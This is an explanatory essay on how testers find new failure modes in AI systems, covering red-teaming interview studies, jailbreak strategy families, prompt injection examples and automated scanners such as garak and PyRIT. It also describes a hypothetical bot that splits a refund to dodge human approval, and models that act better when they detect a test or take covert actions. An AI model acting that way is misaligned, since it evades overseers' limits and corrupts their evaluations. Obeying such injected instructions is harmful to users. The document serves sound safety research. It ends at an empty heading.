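# Creativity in finding new failure modes of AI systems, and whether it can be taught or systematised

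## What is a novel failure mode, and what does creativity have to do with finding one?

A failure mode of an AI system is a kind of wrong behaviour that the system shows under some range of conditions. For example, a shop's customer-service bot might refund the wrong amount whenever an order contains two items at different discounts. A single wrong refund is only an instance of this failure mode, which developers can look for, measure and fix. Developers keep lists of the failure modes they know about, and much of AI testing consists of checking new versions against those lists. Occasionally a tester finds one that is not on any list. How far anyone can teach the ability to find new failure modes, or turn it into a procedure, is an open question with roots in computer security and the psychology of creativity.

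### How a test works

Most of the AI systems discussed here are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in response to an input, or prompt. An agent is a large language model that can use tools to do things like look up an order, send an email or issue a refund, with little human oversight.

In the simplest test, a tester gives the system an input and a judge decides whether the output is a failure. The judge may be a person, a few lines of code that look for a certain phrase, or a second language model with written criteria. Testing agents is a little more complex. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of things afterwards). For example, a booking agent can tell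 the user that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

The guide sketches a test of a support agent handling a refund. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded at most $100, sent a confirmation and marked the ticket as resolved. A second model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the shop's policy. These checks are sensible, but none of the coded ones compares the refund with what the customer paid. A $90 refund on a $20 kettle can pass all of them, and only the second model's reading of the policy might catch the error.

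Judges also sometimes mark a success as a failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better solution than the test allowed for. A pass rate doesn't show such errors. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, increasingly analyses transcripts as well as counting passes, and has found that this helps it better understand how agents fail. One successful run also proves little, because outputs vary. An agent that succeeds on 75% of runs succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

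### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that people can understand the failure and fix it. For example, a shop might ask an employee to spend an afternoon acting as the most awkward customer she can imagine. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. Creativity was part of red teaming before language models existed. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) quotes a definition from the war-gaming tradition that includes "structured, creative and critical thinking techniques".

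A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a shop's bot might be trained never to reveal the endings of the detective novels on sale, but a user gets the murderer's name by asking for it as the answer to a crossword clue. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, divert it from the user's task, so the user is usually the victim. For example, a prankster might post a toaster review that tells any AI reading it to praise pineapples, and the bot then does so in its summary of the reviews.

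The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack works. The two shares can differ widely. If a tester tries to extract the endings of ten novels, ten times each, and succeeds once with each of five novels, the attack has worked in 5% of attempts but for 50% of the novels. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts, and that figure depends heavily on the number of attempts.

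*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for its rival. The first method was scored on the best of 392 outputs for each request, and the second on a single output. An attack that works 1% of the time on one try works at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. The researchers also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, up to 50 times each at a setting that makes outputs more random. At least one output succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier evaluation had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. (The judges were not identical, and some of the requests, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, were hardly harmful.) A high success rate can therefore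 come from repetition alone, so it is not evidence that anyone has found something new. A single example may be better evidence of that. The paper exempts from its criticism red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" and brings up "unknown unknowns" without trying to count them.

### Three levels of novelty

The word "new" can describe very different discoveries. Suppose the shop already knows that its bot gives refunds to people who aren't owed them if they falsely claim to be staff.

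The lowest level of novelty is a new wording of a known technique. For example, the fraudster claims to be a regional auditor instead of the store manager, or makes the claim in Portuguese. The technique, or the way the attack works, is still false authority, and the failure is also the same. Such variants matter because a filter that looks for the word "manager" will miss them, but a machine can generate thousands of them.

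The next kind is a new technique for a known failure. The bot still gives money to someone with no right to it, but the customer doesn't claim any authority. Instead, they upload a photograph of a receipt that contains a written instruction, and the bot follows it. Any defences the shop added against false claims of authority don't help here.

The highest level is a new kind of failure. A shop sets a $100 limit on its bot's refunds so that a human must approve larger ones. An honest customer is owed $240, and the bot issues refunds of $100, $100 and $40. Nobody attacked the bot, the customer is entitled to the full amount, and each payment is within the limit in Anthropic's sketch. But the bot bypassed human approval while helping the customer, which nobody had written down as a failure. Even an inventive search for refund fraud would miss this failure, because a judge that looks for fraud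 would pass the conversation. The flight-booking loophole is the same kind of failure.

A failure's level depends on the list the shop starts from. If the list already includes "the bot exceeds its authority", the split refund is only a new technique for a known failure. Any claim of novelty therefore needs a stated list, and a specific one, because a vague list makes everything look familiar. The levels also don't rank harm. A new wording that costs the shop all its cash is worse than a new kind of failure that costs it four dollars.

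### Why nobody can try everything

Creativity matters in finding failures because testers cannot try every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sequences of 20 words. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each position there would be 10²⁰ messages, which would take a little over three million years to test at a million per second. Testers cannot safely skip the gibberish either, since some jailbreaks work by adding a meaningless string of characters to a request. Longer conversations, uploaded files and variation between runs add still more cases.

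In 2016, Twitter users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist posts within 16 hours of its launch. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but afterwards admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that hand-written tests are too expensive and too few. They had one language model write test inputs for another, and used a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into harmful and harmless) to check the responses. This produces far more tests, but even at a million a second, trying 10²⁰ possible inputs would take about three million years.

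Testers don't have to try every input, because inputs fall into kinds. A bot that handles complaints about kettles can be tested on a few complaints of each kind it treats differently. This works only if the list of kinds is complete, and nobody knows how to guarantee that for general-purpose systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use.

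### What creativity research adds

Psychologists mostly define a creative product as one that is both new and useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), this is so widely accepted that it is called "the standard definition". Novelty alone is not enough, because, as Kant remarked, there can be "original nonsense". A message of twenty random words is almost certainly new to the bot, but it is most likely a worthless test. For a tester, an input is useful if it exposes a failure that somebody has reason to care about.

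Philosophers disagree about the second half of the standard definition, the requirement of value. Berys Gaut holds that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, so a method of torture can qualify. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the requirement, so an elaborate device that fails at its purpose may still be creative. An ingenious test that finds nothing therefore counts as creative on their view but not on the standard definition, and anyone who wants to score testers' creativity has to choose between the two. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, note that researchers widely accept the standard definition but have had trouble quantifying it.

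The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise to the definition and asks how the ideas arise. *Creativity in a Nutshell* distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creative, for "psychological") from ideas that are new in history (H-creative). A twelve-year-old who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, without having read *Macbeth*, has been creative even though Shakespeare wrote it first. So has a tester who thinks up the receipt trick unaided, even if a stranger published it three years ago. Research on teaching the skill is about P-creativity. A developer cares whether the failure is new to its own list, which is a third kind of novelty.

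Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes three ways of getting a new idea:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a tester joins a false claim of authority to a photographed receipt.
- Exploratory creativity moves around inside an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds places nobody has visited. Working through every type of document that the bot can read would be an example.
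- Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules that define the space, so that ideas become possible which were not possible before. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. If organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring; Kekulé gave up the string.

In refund testing, the unspoken rule might be that every failure starts with a dishonest customer. A tester who drops that rule can notice the split refund. Still, Boden's three ways do not match the three levels of novelty neatly, because the ways describe how someone arrives at an idea and the levels describe what the idea is. A tester could also reach the split refund by combining two dull facts, that the bot has a payment limit and that it tries to please. Boden also concedes that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, since even a trivial change of rule allows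 something that the old rules did not. The boundaries in lists of failures are unclear in the same way.

Divergent thinking is producing many different answers to an open question, such as listing every reason money might leave the shop's account. Lateral thinking, Edward de Bono's term from a 1967 book, is deliberately leaving the obvious line of thought to start from somewhere else. School of Thinking's *Edward de Bono’s Lateral Thinking* (2021) compares logical, "vertical" thinking to digging the same hole deeper, and lateral thinking to digging a new one elsewhere. A tester on her two-hundredth version of the fake manager is thinking vertically. De Bono also claims, according to Penguin's page for *Lateral Thinking*, that conventional thinking often inhibits new ideas. A publisher's blurb is not evidence for that, and it takes experiments to find out whether training in such methods helps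 anyone.

Functional fixedness is the tendency to see a thing only in its usual role. The psychologist Karl Duncker, whose work on it appeared in English in 1945, asked people to mount candles on a door at eye level. *Thinking Outside of the Box* (Behrens, 2003) recounts that the table held candles, thumbtacks and three small pasteboard boxes among many other objects, and that the solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. People who found the boxes full of tacks, matches and candles had more trouble than people who found them empty, and Duncker concluded that such fixedness may double the time a solution takes. Behrens illustrates the effect with an old joke about factory guards who search a worker's wheelbarrow week after week and find only packing material, until he admits that he has been stealing wheelbarrows. Testers can have the same blind spot. They may think of a delivery-notes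 field only as a place for delivery notes, and so miss that the bot reads whatever a customer types there.

None of this settles whether a procedure could find novel failure modes. Kant thought that artistic genius follows no rules and cannot be taught. Gaut defends a milder, modern version of this view, in which a creative act cannot follow an exact plan that fixes both the result and the means in advance. That would rule out a script dictating every test input, but not a checklist that directs the tester to the delivery-notes field without specifying what she will find there. Boden was more hopeful about machines. Computer art already had programs that changed their own rules, and she thought such changes were relatively easy to make. She thought it was harder to state one's aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to pick out the good results. In AI testing, the judge has to pick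 them out. A random generator might well produce the split refund on its first night, but a judge built to catch fraud would mark it as a pass.

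## How do people find failures that nobody has listed?

Researchers have mostly studied how people find unlisted failures by asking them. In December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who spent their time getting language models to misbehave. They included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

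The researchers used grounded theory, a method for building a theory out of interviews when there is no theory yet to test. They began with the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, asked each of them whom else to interview, and stopped recruiting once new interviews added little. The activity had no settled name, so the interviewers let participants describe it in their own words. They also asked participants to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing. The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of recordings, or just under an hour per person. The researchers attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages and sorted most of the labels into 16 categories.

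### What the early testers described

Inie and colleagues call the activity "limit-seeking". One participant defined it as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. The participants worked by hand, said they meant no harm, and did it mostly out of curiosity or for fun. One of them would wonder whether a model would do a certain thing, then spend an hour or two in "a sort of a trance state of trial and error".

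The participants often had little idea why an attack worked, and they talked of spells, demons and potions. The researchers call this attitude an "alchemist mindset". One participant objected to the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, whereas he had a pile of unlabelled powders. He also thought that talking about magic kept him honest about how little he understood.

Most attacks took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon, and the testers planned them as they went along. Inie and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, in which a practitioner tries something, sees what happens and revises the idea. Testers relied heavily on intuition, developed over many hours of use, about what a model could do.

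They also relied on each other. One participant said about a dozen people were really active on Twitter, and compared their exchanges to improvised comedy because someone would post something strange and the others would build on it. Even a professional red team that had started from an academic framework "went back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

These accounts come from people who were good at finding failures, or at least well known for it. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to take part. They interviewed nobody who had tried for months and found nothing, so curiosity and a taste for alchemy may lead to discoveries or may just be common among people who post about chatbots. One of the interviewees also helped the researchers analyse the data. The live demonstrations give some protection against faulty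 memory, but a tester who repeats a favourite trick for an interviewer doesn't show how they discovered it.

The models were also early ones. PLOS ONE published the study by Inie and colleagues in January 2025, two years after the interviews, and by then many of the attacks no longer worked on the most popular models. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as saying that the wording of an attack is unlikely to carry over to another model, but that people's underlying strategies typically transfer much better. Later classifications of jailbreaks overlap heavily with the one from the interviews. The researchers take this as support, but it is fairly weak because many of the tricks had spread through the same forums.

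### Five ways past a limit

Inie and colleagues sorted the participants' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, counting one technique twice. The strategies fall into five families. To see how they differ, suppose a tester wants the shop's bot to name a murderer, although it must not reveal the endings of detective novels.

Language strategies change the form of a request but not its content. The tester might ask in an encoding, in programming code or in very formal English, in the hope that the model can process more forms of language than its safety training covered. These strategies also include text that imitates an instruction from the developer. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's words together and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

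Rhetorical strategies try to persuade the model as if it were a person. The tester might start by asking about the weather on the night of a murder and ask for a little more each time, or hide her question inside a translation exercise. The researchers also include a quite different strategy they call Socratic questioning, in which the tester pretends to be naive and asks neutral questions that hint at a nationality, religion or social class, to see whether the model responds with a stereotype.

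Possible-worlds strategies place the question in a world with different rules. One participant had a model imitate a computer that could run any imaginary program. If a program had a bug, the participant told the model that the bug didn't exist. A tester might also describe a country where it is very rude to conceal an ending. These strategies are close to what Boden calls transformational creativity, because the tester drops a rule that everyone else takes for granted.

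Fictionalising strategies change the genre, the story or the speaker but leave the world as it is. One participant got instructions for raising the dead by asking for them as a poem. A tester might also ask for a murderer's farewell letter to his mother.

Stratagems exploit how the model works as a machine. Its outputs vary, so the tester can ask again, start a new conversation or increase the randomness setting. She can also ask the model how she should have phrased her question.

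Nearly all of these techniques help testers reach a failure they already have in mind. The shop, for example, knew about spoilers before she arrived. One participant said that he was full of ideas once he had an actual goal, and that much of the difficulty was knowing what was worth trying. The taxonomy is therefore much more informative about new techniques, the second level of novelty, than about new kinds of failure. Socratic questioning is a partial exception, because the tester doesn't need to know in advance which stereotype will appear.

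The researchers also left most ordinary use of the models out of their analysis, although it can expose failures too. One participant, who used none of the 35 techniques, was trying out a counselling model and told it about some everyday problems. It replied that he should probably kill himself.

### Novices and experts

Interviews with well-known testers can't show what other people would do. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked 92 people to get a believable fake news story out of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The study recruited 46 people who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below on a scale of 1 to 10, and 46 who rated it higher. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their attacks. Nobody saw example jailbreaks beforehand, and everyone had unlimited attempts.

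The self-rated experts more often obtained detailed stories, while some novices failed at every attempt. Thirty-nine novices began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with only 11 experts, and this never worked. But 41 of the experts copied existing jailbreaks to some degree, often down to the names of the fictional characters. Novices came up with several of the same strategies on their own, and the researchers found the novices' versions more varied. One new pattern presented the request as a way of protecting somebody, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed story.

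Yu and colleagues suggest that the novices' attempts may have been more varied because known examples had influenced them less. This fits older research on fixation, the tendency to get stuck on one line of ideas. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), examples can activate concepts that people then reuse without realising it, and just telling people to avoid fixation rarely helps. But the evidence from the experiment is thin. The researchers got the impression of greater variety from reading the attempts and did not measure it, and few of the "experts" rated themselves at 8 or above.

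Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, but with only 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers then built a program that rewrote 766 of the failed attempts, with up to 100 tries at each, and 729 of them succeeded. Repeated rewriting could therefore make up for much of a lack of ingenuity, at least against GPT-3.5.

*Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes a game of the same name that was meant to collect better evidence. Players, at an arcade cabinet or online, choose between six chatbots and try to make each one misbehave, for example by getting a children's storyteller to swear or a car dealer's bot to give away a car. The designers regard jailbreaking as creative problem solving that needs convergent thinking (judging which ideas are any good) as well as divergent thinking. They planned to record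 every attempt, successful or not, and to look at how many ideas a player has, how much the ideas vary and whether the player gets stuck.

The interviews lack failed attempts. The game might supply them, but Valentim and colleagues do not appear to have published any results from it. The nearest substitute is *Cracking Aegis* (2025), a study of a similar game in which players had to persuade a chatbot that they were someone else. Two researchers sorted 22 players' messages into twelve strategies, including feigning an injury or some other weakness.

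In the experiment and in both games, the designers chose the goal. A player can surprise them with a new way to get a free car, but gets no credit if the car dealer's bot gives dangerous advice about brakes.

### When testing is a job

People who build tests for a living also inherit many of their goals. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test inputs. Twenty of them saw red teaming as exploring a space too big to search completely. The other two saw it as closer to detecting content already defined as harmful.

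Their exploration was often narrow. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections, along with the categories of harm that someone else had chosen. One found that a collection of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same few in different words. Nineteen tested only single messages, not whole conversations. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so practice inside companies may differ.

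One participant fixed 22 categories of risk before testing began, while another read real conversations between users and a chatbot and then grouped what had gone wrong into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that fixed categories can miss unexpected harms, whereas categories drawn up afterwards depend more on the judgement of whoever does the grouping. The second approach has an advantage for finding new kinds of failure, because someone reads the conversations before deciding what counts as a failure.

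The instructions testers receive can narrow their search. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that the range of risks covered is "a design decision rather than a discovery". They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions were very broad or very specific than when they were in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm. This doesn't contradict the idea that examples make people less original, because the attacker was a machine and the measure was success. Examples can help testers succeed while also making their attacks more alike.

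Microsoft's red team recommends starting from the harm, based on more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to ask first what the system can do and where people will use it, then what could go wrong as a result, and only then how someone might bring that about. The same model may be fairly harmless when it helps people write stories but not when it summarises patients' records. The hobbyists, by contrast, tended to begin with "would it do this?"

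The team also imitates users who mean no harm. In one operation it asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without mentioning their sex, and counted how often the model showed each as a man or a woman. In others, testers played people who were grieving or thinking of hurting themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that a harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident, and complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. They argue that standard benchmarks don't fill this gap, because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that people already know about.

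Testers found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One image-reading model usually refused illegal requests that testers typed, but often complied when they put the request in a picture. In another case, the flaw was in an outdated video component, so a tester who looked only at the language model would have missed it. Security engineers had known about that type of flaw for years.

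Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that human judgement and creativity remain crucial. This is their own job, so they are well placed to judge but also have a stake in the answer. They wrote in January 2025, and whether people still find failures that the best automated attackers miss is a separate question. They selected their case studies and don't say how many failures they found or how many operations found nothing, so readers can't use the report to compare starting from harms with any other method.

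### From an oddity to a failure mode

The accounts in these studies fit together into a rough sequence, although none of the studies follows a single discovery from beginning to end. The shop's $240 refund, split into three payments that were each within the $100 limit, illustrates the sequence.

First, someone has to notice something odd. The output shows three payments where the tester expected one. None of them breaks a rule, so she will notice only if she has an idea of what normal looks like and reads the output. A participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked a model in two languages whether long use of a mobile phone would affect his eyesight. The English answer warned of serious harm and added that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer told him not to worry and to keep using the phone. The question was innocent, and either answer alone might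 have passed for a bad joke. Noticing may become harder as models improve. A participant in the study by Inie and colleagues feared that once models rarely made things up, people would forget what invented answers looked like and stop checking.

The tester then guesses at the cause. The bot may have split the refund to avoid the limit, or the payment system may have timed out and the bot tried again with smaller amounts. These would be different failures with different fixes. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study explained his successes by supposing that a model attaches itself to a context, so changing the context changes which priorities come first. Such guesses are hard to confirm from outside, so some testers wrote the hidden instructions themselves. They then knew exactly what the model was supposed to protect and could tell when it had revealed it.

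The tester then varies the input to test her guess. With the payment system running normally, she tries refunds of $90, $110 and $240. If the bot splits every refund above $100, she has found a failure mode rather than a single strange transaction. Yu and colleagues did this systematically with one successful jailbreak, changing one part at a time. Renaming the fictional AI character made little difference, but removing the passages that forbade refusals cut the success rate by almost half. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed used a spreadsheet, with attack methods along one side and attributes such as age or religion along the other, to look for combinations where the model failed. Repetition matters too. Microsoft's team sent each of its office prompts to the image generator 50 times.

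An idea from another field often helps. An auditor would recognise the split refund, because employees have long divided purchases to stay below the amount that needs a manager's signature. That comparison suggests testing whether the bot also spreads payments over several days or accounts. The early testers borrowed from improvised theatre, religious services and the ways people persuade each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots treat people in distress. Borrowing can also come earlier in the process, by supplying the guess about the cause or by leading someone to notice the oddity in the first place.

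Finally, the tester shares what she has found. Others try it on different systems, combine it with their own tricks and sometimes show that the first explanation was wrong. Developers add the failure to their lists and try to fix it, which is partly why so many of the attacks from the interviews stopped working. But much of the evidence about how failures are discovered is lost at this stage. Most participants in the study by Inie and colleagues had no structured way of recording their prompts or the outputs, and many thought they should have one. People mainly shared screenshots of attacks that had worked. When the interviewers asked one participant whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, he couldn't think of a time when his team had failed. He may have been right about those early models, but without a record of the attempts, nobody can check or work out how many equally imaginative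 ones failed.

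## What do automated scanners miss, and why?

An automated scanner sends a large set of test inputs to a system, uses an automated judge to mark the outputs, and usually logs every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones. Most human testers never kept such records. But a scanner can report a failure only if one of its inputs provokes it and the judge recognises it, so it can miss a new kind of failure at either step.

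### The parts of a scanner

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four free scanners and finds the same basic design in all of them. Each scanner sends attacks to the system under test, uses a judge to decide which ones worked, and reports the results.

One of the four is garak, from the chip company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes. Each probe sends prompts designed to provoke one kind of failure, such as leaking private data or recommending software packages that don't exist. Some probes send stored text, while others adapt to the system's responses. Components called buffs can paraphrase, encode or translate the prompts first. The judges, which garak calls detectors, check each response for the failure that the probe targets. NVIDIA labels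 its probes with the techniques that Inie and colleagues collected in their interviews, so a routine scan now includes some of the tricks that hobbyists were sharing in 2022.

Suppose the shop uses garak to check whether its bot reveals the endings of detective novels. A probe contains ten prompts asking for the murderer's name, a buff translates them into Portuguese, and garak sends each one five times by default. A detector then searches the 50 responses for the word "butler". If the bot gives away the ending every time but answers in Portuguese, using the word *mordomo* for "butler", the detector finds no matches and the shop gets a perfect score.

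PyRIT, from Microsoft, has similar parts but leaves more of the assembly to the user. Users choose a set of prompts, an attack, a target and a judge, and can stack "converters" that rephrase a prompt in many ways or turn it into a Word document. An attack can run over several turns of conversation. The target doesn't have to be a language model, so a tester can plant an instruction in a storage account and see what happens when a model reads it later. PyRIT also has an interface for running attacks manually.

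The reports can look more exact than they are. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, and warns against comparing scores from different probes. garak prints confidence intervals, but according to garak's *Reporting*, these account for a detector's mistakes only if someone has measured how often it makes them. Otherwise, the intervals are calculated as if the detector were perfect.

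### How often the judges are wrong

Brokman and colleagues graded more than a thousand responses by hand and compared their verdicts with the scanners'. The worst scanner misjudged 37% of successful attacks. One automated judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had just written that it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the model had left out a colon. A third judge, a language model, detected that half of a response contained what the attacker wanted but marked the response safe because the other half contained a refusal.

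Those were 2024 versions, but later ones have similar problems. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models. Garak's own judges, most of which follow fixed rules, and a language model then marked the same responses. The two disagreed more than 5% of the time in 22 categories, more than half the time in six, and 97% of the time in one. If both had marked at random, they would have disagreed about half the time, so in that last category they must have applied almost opposite criteria for success.

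Erez and colleagues raised accuracy from 72% to 89% with better judges, but they took the correct answers from another language model and checked them against a smaller set of human labels.

Microsoft's PyRIT has gone through a similar change. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that the tool at first looked for words such as "Sorry" and later used language models as judges. The new judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful content behind polite disclaimers. In a multi-turn conversation, PyRIT stops attacking as soon as the judge marks an attempt as successful, so a false alarm can end the search before it has found anything.

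The team therefore had people grade several hundred responses. The most accurate of the ten judges listed in Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* matched the human grades 83% of the time. It counts any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. It caught 96% of the real successes, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. Another judge, which checks whether the attacker got what they wanted, raised fewer false alarms but missed 30% of the successes.

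False alarms are a particular problem when real failures are rare. Microsoft's figures imply that the refusal-based judge flagged about 28% of the responses in which the attack had not worked. If 10 of 1,000 responses were real failures, a judge like this would flag nearly all ten along with about 280 others, and someone would have to read them all.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them were wrong. The first judge had already filtered out the obvious refusals, leaving difficult cases, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary outputs.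 The study can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it passed.

All of these error rates are for failures that somebody had already described. Nobody can measure how often a judge misses an undescribed kind of failure, because there are no labelled examples of it.

### Nobody has written the probe

A scanner's library may contain nothing that provokes the failure. Giskard, which makes another of the four scanners, warns users that when a scan finds nothing, this shows only that the scenarios it generated did not break the agent.

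Combining known attacks makes a library much bigger but may add little variety. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-built ones, all aimed at getting help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives or cyberattacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas. Against the model Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations and 385 of the 500 expert-built ones were universal.

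The experts were clearly much better than the random search at choosing combinations, but they succeeded most on the same models and subjects. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts exploited the same weaknesses more effectively instead of finding different ones. The experts were choosing from the same 67 blocks, so this doesn't show that they can't find different weaknesses. But it does show that even a hundred million combinations may add little if they all come from the same set of blocks.

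garak's developers are trying to cover more ground by separating the technique of an attack from the behaviour it is meant to produce. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes this feature, which was still experimental in July 2026. A tester can take one technique and try it against many behaviours, including pairs that nobody has tried before. But the list of behaviours comes mainly from published research, and the developers don't intend it to be exhaustive. If nobody has written about bots that split refunds to avoid asking a human, the behaviour won't be on the list. Trained attackers can write probes that nobody has stored, although they tend to settle on a few kinds that work.

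### The judge sees nothing wrong

Sometimes a probe does provoke a new failure, but the judge marks it as a pass, as a fraud detector would with the split refund. A judge can also miss a familiar failure in a slightly different form. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a detector for a well-known jailbreak that asks the model to start its answer with a certain label. The detector looks for the label, so it misses answers that comply with the harmful request but leave out the label.

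garak can also include behaviours in its list that no detector can yet recognise. A setting lets the user decide whether to test them anyway. The tests will produce responses but no verdicts, which is still useful if somebody reads the responses.

Reading the responses that a scanner marked as fine may be one of the better ways to use it for discovery. garak saves a full report of every attempt and a shorter "hit log" of the attempts its detectors counted as successful attacks. The hit log contains only failures the detectors can already recognise, so a new kind of failure is more likely to be in the full report, among thousands of responses marked as fine.

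Another option is to give the judge a broader question, which can reveal more kinds of problem but also gives people more false alarms to check. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) had two language models read records of agents taking tests and look for problems with the tests themselves. They found some clear ones, such as CORE-Bench tasks that accidentally included the answer, word for word, in the agent's working files. An ordinary judge would have marked a copied answer as correct. But the models also flagged many records in which human graders found little or nothing wrong, and they tended to treat ambiguous cases as more serious than people did.

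### The failure isn't in one response

Some failures are visible only when someone compares responses, such as the contradictory English and Chinese answers about mobile phones and eyesight. A detector that checks one response at a time can't detect these failures.

Other failures can occur only when the model is part of a working system. The shop's bot can't split a refund unless it can make payments and has a limit on them. Both garak and PyRIT can be connected to complete applications, but the shop still has to write code to check the payments themselves and decide whether to let the scanner issue real refunds. Testing on a copy of the payment system is safer, but the copy may lack the detail that causes the failure.

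Adding more agents makes this harder. Suppose a shop's bot sends a $5 voucher with every apology, and a customer's shopping agent replies to each voucher by thanking the bot and mentioning another small disappointment. Every message is polite and every voucher is within the rules, but by morning the shop has given away 4,000 vouchers. To find this failure, a tester would have to run both agents together for long enough and count the vouchers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) starts from the view that traditional security testing is no longer enough for autonomous systems, and examines how well PyRIT handles threats to agents, including those involving their memory.

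### The test looks like a test

Many scanner prompts are unlike anything a normal customer would write. One of garak's techniques asks for forbidden information in the style of a dead relative's bedtime stories. This oddness can make a system look safer than it is, in two ways.

First, developers may have already seen the scanner's prompts. Timm and colleagues adapted public attacks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact versions in circulation. A good score on a stored probe may mean only that the developer found the prompt in the same public sources as the people who built the scanner.

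The model may also work out that someone is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mix of tests and real conversations and asked them to tell which was which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now more than a year old.

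Models can behave better when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user, and varied whether the models' written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The models took fewer covert actions when it did. A better judge can't fix this, because the output it receives is harmless. The tester needs a more realistic test, or a record of what the system does in ordinary use.

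### Glitch tokens

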